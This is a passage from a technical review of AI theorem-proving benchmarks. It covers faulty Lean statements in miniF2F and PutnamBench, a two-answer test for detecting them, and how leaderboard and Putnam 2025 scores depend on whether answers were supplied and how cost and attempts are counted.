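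The method of checking also matters. Ospanov and colleagues used an automated judge, built from 2024 language models, to grade Lean translations that a model called Herald produced for the miniF2F test problems. The judge approved 97.5% of the translations, while human experts approved 62.7%. *Fyan* (2026), a paper on formalizing whole documents, compares a model's one-shot verdict with a structured audit on 300 statements. For 22 statements, the audit was right and the one-shot verdict was wrong, and six of those statements had errors in scope, quantifiers or intervals. The error in the one-way theorem for the 1962 problem is similar, in that every symbol in the theorem looks reasonable.

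### What corrections do to scores

Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements and published two new versions. The first keeps the answers in the theorems. The second restores the original wording of the IMO and AMC problems. It therefore removes answers that the contests didn't provide and makes the prover choose among the options in multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of the 244 test problems that each prover solved in 32 attempts.

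| Prover | Original miniF2F | Corrected, answers kept | Corrected, contest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Correcting the statements lowered the scores by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though the statements still included the answers. Restoring the contest wording lowered them by another 2 to 4 points. This second drop is a poor estimate of how much including the answers raises scores, because IMO and AMC problems make up less than a third of miniF2F and the AMC problems still list the possible answers. The first drop shows that repairs alone can lower a score by as much as the gap between the two settings on miniF2F in *Discover and Prove*, which was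 14 problems, or about 6 points. However, Liu and colleagues made far fewer repairs.

Most of the known errors made problems easier. Ospanov and colleagues classed 45 test statements as "excessively simplified", meaning that the original formalizer had substantially changed the goal. Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 33 of these before correction and 13 afterwards. Repairing the 13 unprovable test statements allowed the provers to solve between four and eight of them.

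Goedel-Prover-V2 doesn't fit this explanation as well. It lost 19 problems overall, but the simplified and unprovable groups account for a net loss of only two. The other 17 must have come from statements outside those groups, either because other edits made them harder or because the prover happened to solve fewer of them the second time.

### When two different answers are provable

For problems with exactly one answer, Lin and colleagues use a test that needs neither a judge nor a correct translation for comparison. If Lean accepts proofs of the same statement with two different values in the answer slot, the statement is wrong, because a faithful statement would be false for at least one of them. The candy problem described earlier fails this test because its statement can be proved with either 3 or 6 as the answer.

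The test also catches less obvious errors. One problem asks for the quotient when $x^6-3$ is divided by $x+1$. Its Lean version asks for a polynomial $q$ such that

$$x^6-3=(x+1)q+r$$

for some polynomial $r$. It should also require the remainder $r$ to be a constant. Without that condition, any $q$ works, since $r$ can make up the difference. Lean accepted both 1 and 2 as the quotient.

Another problem concerns a strictly increasing sequence of positive integers in which $a_{2k-1}$, $a_{2k}$ and $a_{2k+1}$ form a geometric sequence for every positive integer $k$. The Lean version also included $k=0$. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $2\cdot 0-1$ is 0 and the condition becomes $a_0^2=a_0a_1$. This forces $a_0=a_1$, which contradicts the assumption that the sequence is increasing. Any answer can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepted 1 as well as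 the correct answer, 504. If the statement had already included 504, it would have looked correct, and a prover could have earned credit just by finding the contradiction.

Lin and colleagues applied the test to statements written by three open-weight translation models, again with eight candidate answers each. Across all their runs, the test flagged 225 statements, or 6.1%. This is a minimum for the share of wrong statements, because the provers often couldn't prove a statement with any value. In the main experiment, they proved at least one value for 46% of the statements, and the test flagged about an eighth of those. On the 2025 AIME, they proved a value for only 20.3% of the statements, and the test flagged 12.2% of all the statements. So about three in five of the AIME statements that had a proof were demonstrably wrong.

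Lin and colleagues also tested statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, and flagged 11 of 626 problems (1.8%). This figure is not directly comparable with the 6.1%, which counts statements. A problem could have several statements and was flagged if any of them was bad. The provers' attempts also followed a different schedule.

To check the flags, Lin and colleagues showed the 225 statements to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The models agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two values, both models reversed their judgments on all 17. This reversal isn't strong evidence, since the follow-up question strongly suggested it. A better argument is that a statement must be wrong if the problem has only one answer and the two accepted values are unequal.

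The test misses any faulty statement that still has only one provable answer. The miniF2F problem with the extra assumption $c=2$ passes because 26 is the only value that works. Unprovable statements also pass, including the cube-root problem and the first version of Putnam 2008 B5. The test would catch the faulty minimum statement only if the prover tried a second value, such as $-5$. It doesn't apply to problems with several correct answers, so Lin and colleagues left out four of their 630 problems.

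### Whether an answer slot prevents errors

An incomplete statement is much easier to notice when the theorem has an answer slot than when it already contains the correct answer. If the minimum example only requires a lower bound for $x^2-2x+1$, a solver can enter $-1000$. If the 1962 problem only requires a set that contains every solution, a solver can enter the set of all real numbers. A formalizer who considers such answers has a reason to require the least value or the exact set of solutions.

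A formal statement can give the answer and still be complete. For the 1962 problem, the formalizer can write that the set of solutions equals the interval from $-1$ to $1-\sqrt{127}/32$. PutnamBench's answer-given statements work this way, since they use the same theorem as the versions that withhold the answer. The old version of that 1962 problem was incomplete because it stated only a one-way implication.

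An answer slot also gives the formalizer more to get wrong, including the slot's type and the variables that the answer may depend on. Ospanov and colleagues measured something close to this when they had Kimina's translation model write Lean statements for both corrected versions of miniF2F. Human experts judged 91.0% of the test statements correct when the English problems included the answers, but only 75.4% when the problems kept the contest wording. The automated judge rated more than 98% of each set correct, so it did not detect the difference. Part of the drop may come from the multiple-choice options, which are awkward to express in Lean. OpenAI's o4-mini made a different mistake on Problem 2 of the 1960 IMO when it solved the problem and wrote the answer into its translation, which turned an answer-withheld problem into an answer-given one.

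A correct answer in the slot doesn't guarantee a faithful statement either. In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu and colleagues give an example that asks whether there is a positive real number $\alpha$ such that $\lfloor\alpha^n\rfloor-n$ is even for every positive integer $n$, where $\lfloor\alpha^n\rfloor$ is $\alpha^n$ rounded down. Their Lean version replaces $\lfloor\alpha^n\rfloor$ with $\alpha(n)$, where $\alpha$ can be any function from the natural numbers to the integers. This makes the question trivial, because choosing $\alpha(n)=n$ makes every difference 0, which is even. The answer is `True` for both versions, so neither comparing it with a reference nor applying the two-answer test would reveal the error.

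## What leaderboards and live contests have reported

In July 2024, the best available methods could prove only one of PutnamBench's 640 Lean problems. By the end of August 2026, one system had proved all 672. The PutnamBench team keeps a public leaderboard with separate with-answer and no-answer tracks. Until recently nearly every entry was on the with-answer track, so the rise from 1 to 672 mostly reflects how well systems can prove answers they are given. Recent contests provide separate evidence, from problems that were new at the time.

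### From 1 problem to 672

Progress was slow at first. In March 2025, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the leading entry, Self-play Theorem Prover, had solved 8 of 657 problems with 4,096 attempts at each. They also gave several general-purpose models one attempt per problem. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nothing, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with three. (DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also scored zero until the team found a bug in its evaluation code that had rejected correct proofs. After the fix, each had one.)

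Some of the failed proofs contained the right mathematics. The team posted four attempts at Putnam 1988 B1, the problem about composite numbers, and all four used values that work. But o3-mini and the Gemini model then used a tactic that doesn't apply there in Lean 4, DeepSeek-R1 did not introduce the assumptions, and Claude's closing calculation failed. George Tsoukalas predicted that a model that could revise its proof using Lean's error messages could top the leaderboard. A day later a forum user, GasStationManager, posted a correct proof of B1 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written with this kind of feedback.

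By December, ordinary coding agents could use feedback to prove many PutnamBench problems. In *The Three Horsemen*, Patel (2025) told Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to replace the `sorry` in each PutnamBench file and compile the result. The best setup proved 213 problems, enough for third place on the leaderboard at the time, and all the setups together proved 220.

Specialized systems scored higher. The table combines the scores above with Logical Intelligence's reports on its Aleph Prover system and the leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. Hilbert, from researchers at Apple and UC San Diego, held the record before Aleph.

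| Date | System | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts |
| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts on average, by its developers' count |
| November 2025 | Aleph Prover | 500 of 660 | About $23 per solved problem |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | About $54 |
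| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 | About $68 |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | About $74 |

The main technical change was in how systems use Lean. Early provers typically wrote complete proofs and relied on one of them compiling. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, in which a general-purpose model first tries to prove the theorem directly and revises its attempt in response to Lean's errors. If that fails, the model proposes lemmas and writes a proof of the theorem that assumes them, using `sorry` only in place of the lemmas' proofs. Lean can check this sketch, which confirms that proving the lemmas will prove the theorem. A language model also reviews whether the lemmas are any easier than the original theorem. The system then treats each lemma as a new theorem and keeps whatever it has proved for reuse. This process takes much more computation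 than writing a few proofs. Aleph's accepted proofs contain 18 lemmas and theorems on average, and Aleph called Lean about 2,500 times per problem.

Kung and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing whole proofs, solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in 128 attempts at each, while the same model inside LEAP solved all 12. Gemini's trouble was largely with Lean itself. On 60 olympiad-style problems, giving it a correct English proof to translate didn't raise the number it solved in 128 attempts. More attempts alone also help only slowly. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that raising the number of independent attempts from 64 to 2,048 increased the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 59 to 93.

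Aleph's last problems were far more expensive than its first. With a limit of $100 per problem, it solved 500 at an average of $23. Logical Intelligence then allowed a further $300 on each remaining problem, which yielded 137 more at an average of $168, including most of the earlier failed attempts. Another $1,000 per problem yielded 31 more, at an average of $349. The last four added about $4,300 to a total bill of $49,714. (Logical Intelligence had corrected 27 of the 28 faulty statements mentioned earlier by January, so at most one of the 668 proofs from that month can have relied on an error from that group.)

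Prices have since fallen sharply. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a free proving service built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training in Lean. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems for the equivalent of 17 cents each, counting failed attempts. The first run proved 86% of the problems, and later runs that restarted from saved work proved all the rest except Putnam 1979 B5 and 2021 A6.

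### Which scores came with the answers

Logical Intelligence doesn't say whether Aleph's statements included the answers, but they almost certainly did. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues counted 33 with-answer entries and two no-answer entries on the leaderboard for Lean, and their own result of 17 out of 346 led the no-answer track. Aleph had solved 668 problems by then and Hilbert 462, so both entries must have been on the with-answer track. In November, Ganguly and colleagues marked only one of their listed entries as no-answer, and it wasn't Aleph.

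Aleph has access to the original English problems, which can help a system plan a proof, but this doesn't change the setting because the contest questions don't include their answers.

A test's rules can also show whether the answers were supplied. Patel forbade the agents to change any supporting definition, and an answer slot is such a definition, so the answers must already have been filled in. The folder name, `solutions_replaced_new`, also suggests this. EUREKA's checker likewise requires every definition that a theorem uses to stay unchanged.

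The scores of 668 of 672 and 17 of 346 belong to different systems, so the gap between them does not show that strong systems do far worse when they have to find the answers. The 17 came from GPT-5.4 paired with Goedel-Prover-V2. In the *Discover and Prove* tests, that prover solved only an estimated 26 answer problems even when given the answers. The fairer comparison is therefore between 17 and about 26, and even some of that difference may come from running the prover in two different setups.

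The budgets also differed widely. Sun and colleagues spent about $475 on 346 problems, or $1.37 each, while Aleph's average in January was $68 per solved problem, about 50 times as much. Aleph, Hilbert and Seed-Prover 1.5, a ByteDance system that had solved 581 problems, had no scores on the no-answer track. Discover and Prove solved 19 of 340 answer problems in the same setting, so 17 was not the best published result. Because the no-answer track had only two entries, it reflected developers' choices about what to test more than their systems' abilities.

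Five months later, the results on that track had changed a great deal. When Ganguly and colleagues checked the leaderboard on November 13, 2026, it listed a system named Midas Prover at 100% with the answers withheld, at a cost of $6.17 per problem. That cost is within the range for entries that scored 100% with the answers provided, which ran from $0.17 to $74.

One would expect a system that combined the best available methods to get a perfect score without being given the answers. GPT-5.4 with a Python interpreter had already found 303 of the 346 answers, and several systems could prove every theorem once the answer was in place. The significance of Midas Prover's score depends on how its answers were checked, which Ganguly and colleagues don't describe. If every file that compiled had been accepted, GPT-5.4 would have scored 41% on the answer problems instead of 2%. A circular answer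 can't help on the proof problems, which make up about half of PutnamBench, so a score of 100% would require real proofs of at least those.

Subject to that check, Midas Prover's result shows that a system can complete PutnamBench without receiving the answers from the benchmark. It doesn't show how well the system would find answers to new questions, because most of the Putnam answers have been public for years.

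### How reporting changes a score

Hilbert solved 462 of the benchmark's 660 problems, or 70.0%. Twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam were added later, and Ganguly and colleagues list the same result as 68.8%, which is 462 out of 672 and treats the new problems as failures.

*Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on a system for formalizing research mathematics, uses 32 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, so each is worth about three percentage points. The sample has only one problem from the first position in an exam session, where the easiest problems usually are, but 11 from the fourth position and seven from the last. A system could easily score lower on this sample than on the whole benchmark.

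The choice of problems matters even more on CombiBench, which has only 100. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers tested it on 77 of them, and VERITAS's developers used only the 55 proof problems. One version of Discover and Prove solved ten CombiBench problems, eight that were proof problems and two that needed an answer. It therefore scores 10% on the full set, 15% on the proof problems and 4% on the answer problems. If all ten solved problems were among the 77 used for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, it would score 13% on that subset.

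It is reasonable to test a prover on only the 55 proof problems. But if it scores 15% on them and another system scores 10% on the full benchmark, the gap may reflect the different problems rather than ability.

Systems on the with-answer track also receive different amounts of help. Mistral Prover scored 97.9% when given English reference proofs, which normally contain the answer and the argument for it. Goedel-Architect, a system that plans proofs as networks of lemmas, solved 75.6% of the problems from the Lean statements, with one attempt at each. With English guidance, help from Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to four attempts, it solved 88.8%. Ganguly and colleagues note these differences in their table, but a ranking alone doesn't show them. An English proof is usually a much bigger hint than an answer, so the label "with answer" understates the help that some of these systems had.

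Agents have made attempt counts even harder to compare. In the Lean forum thread *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?*, Xue (2026) asked what pass@N could mean on the leaderboard when a prover can check its own proofs. Jason Rute replied that some researchers count every model call, while others count a whole agent run as one attempt. This is why Hilbert and Aleph report vastly different numbers, even though they use similar methods and are both expensive.

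Logical Intelligence described Aleph's 668 solutions as coming from a single attempt per problem, but the company had run the hardest problems up to three times with rising budgets. On one problem in the eventual complete set, Aleph called Lean 37,061 times. The leaderboard lists the January result with a limit of $1,400 per problem, the sum of the limits for the three runs, whereas the company's page gives the last run's own limit of $1,000.

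Dollar figures are easier to compare, though they also depend on the accounting. A system from NEAR AI reached 100% on PutnamBench, after repairs to two statements, at a reported $0.17 per problem. At the prices Ganguly and colleagues use for EUREKA, the same run would cost $0.49 per problem. EUREKA's own $0.17 covers only tokens because the service runs on publicly funded computers, and the tokens are priced at DeepSeek's rates for its cheapest hours. If reused input cost ten times as much, EUREKA's figure would rise to $0.45.

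### The 2025 Putnam, live and afterwards

A new contest removes some of these difficulties because no solutions are available to copy or remember on the day of the exam. The 2025 Putnam took place on December 6. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's mathematicians gathered to work on the exam alongside their system, AxiomProver. An official proctor sent them the problems after each session began. AxiomProver had proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the exam, and it finished the other four over the following days. Eight complete solutions would be worth 80 of the 120 points. The median human score that year was 2, and the highest was 110.

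At least four of the 12 problems (A2, A3, A4 and A5) ask for an answer. Somebody had to translate each into Lean without an official answer to put in. If the statements contained answers, those came from AxiomProver or from the people in the room. Axiom calls the solutions autonomous, which suggests that the system found the answers, but it doesn't report who wrote the Lean statements or when the answers went in.

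Including the answer in the statement could have helped considerably on A4. The problem asks for the smallest $k$ such that there are 2,025 real $k$-by-$k$ matrices, arranged in a ring, in which two different matrices commute exactly when they are neighbors. (Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result.) One of Axiom's mathematicians found an arrangement with $k=2025$ and began to suspect that the answer grew with the number of matrices. Another had ruled out $k=2$ and guessed 3, which is correct. A statement that included the answer would have settled their initial disagreement.

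But it wouldn't have supplied the construction. AxiomProver used projections onto lines in three-dimensional space as its matrices. Projections onto two different lines commute exactly when the lines are perpendicular, so the task is to arrange 2,025 lines in a ring with each perpendicular to its two neighbors and to no others. Most of the Lean proof checks that such a ring exists, and a prover given the answer 3 would still have had to find the ring.

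Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives times of 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5, and counts both among the eight problems solved during the exam. But each Putnam session lasts 180 minutes, and Axiom received the B problems only after the second session had started, so these can't be the times from receiving each problem to finishing its proof. They may add up work done in parallel, or come from a later run.

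Other groups later tried the same exam, using statements from more settled sources. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for an agent built on general-purpose models, using Lean statements from the developers of Seed-Prover 1.5. The agent spent more than half of its total running time, 34 hours, on A5. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) also reports 12 out of 12, using PutnamBench's versions of the statements. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports 11 with the same versions, but for four of those 11 the system started from an English proof written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

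| System | Solved | When reported | What it worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 8 during the exam, 12 within days | December 2025 | Problems received live; author of the Lean statements not reported |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | January 2026 | Lean statements from Seed-Prover 1.5's developers |
| MerLean-Prover | 12 | May 2026 | Lean statements from PutnamBench |
| LEAP | 12 | June 2026 | Lean statements, without English proofs |
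| Goedel-Architect | 11 | June 2026 | Lean statements from PutnamBench; English proofs by Gemini for four problems |
| EUREKA | 12 | November 2026 | Lean statements from PutnamBench |

Kung and colleagues say that LEAP received only the Lean statements. This rules out English proofs but not necessarily answers, since the statement for A4 could include the fact that $k=3$. PutnamBench's maintainers supply the answers in its files after the contest.

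*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the exam in Rocq for about three days. The Rocq statements came from automatic translation of Numina's and Axiom's Lean versions, combined with the English text. Any answer or mistake in a Lean version could easily have carried over into the Rocq version.

When Numina's team announced its result, Joseph Myers asked how much people had adjusted after seeing the problems. He distinguished between a system frozen before the exam, one run once with settings people chose afterwards, and one that people kept adjusting in response to failures. He would call the frozen system's result a genuine AI solution, but repeated adjustment looked to him more like collaboration between people and AI. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, replied that the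 team had calculated the budgets after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had itself decided to split up A5. The reply rules out some kinds of human help, but Liu did not say whether there had been earlier, failed runs.

Reported scores for the same system also sometimes differ. *MerLean-Prover* lists the prover Aristotle at 10 out of 12 on this exam, while Kung and colleagues solved 9 with it in two runs. On a 12-problem exam, each problem is worth about eight percentage points. *MechMath* (2026) reports scores of 9 and 11 for two versions of one system, each under a fixed budget.

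The exam problems also stopped being new fairly quickly. Axiom released its Lean proofs on January 8, 2026, so a system tested in May or November faced problems with public solutions in both English and Lean. Switching off web search, as in the Rocq experiment, prevents a system from looking up these solutions, but its model may have learned them in training. The eight proofs from exam day are the best evidence here that a system can handle unseen problems. However, without a record of when each answer was added to its Lean file, they don't show whether the system found the answers itself.

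### Olympiads in 2026

Goedel-Architect had a similar test on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers wrote the Lean statements themselves, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, and report that the contest took place after the training cutoff of every model in the system. Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems, each time starting from an English proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Memorization can't explain these results, but the Lean prover had an outline to follow, including any answer the problem required, so the three solutions measure the combined system rather than the prover alone.

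For the 2026 IMO, Ganguly and colleagues list three systems with Lean proofs of all six problems: AxiomProver, EasyProver (which uses Claude Fable 5) and HOA (which uses GPT-5.6 Sol). EUREKA proved five, missing Problem 3, and also proved five of the six problems from 2025. Across these two exams and the 2025 Putnam, EUREKA proved only 5 of 24 problems in its first recorded runs. Restarts raised the total to 22, whereas IMO contestants cannot retry a paper after its four and a half hours are up.

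The answer format greatly affects such comparisons. Myers observed that every problem at the 2025 IMO except the geometry problem asks the contestant to determine something. EUREKA's one failure there was Problem 6, a combinatorics problem, so four of its five successes were on problems that ask for an answer. Under its checker's rules, it was probably given those four answers.
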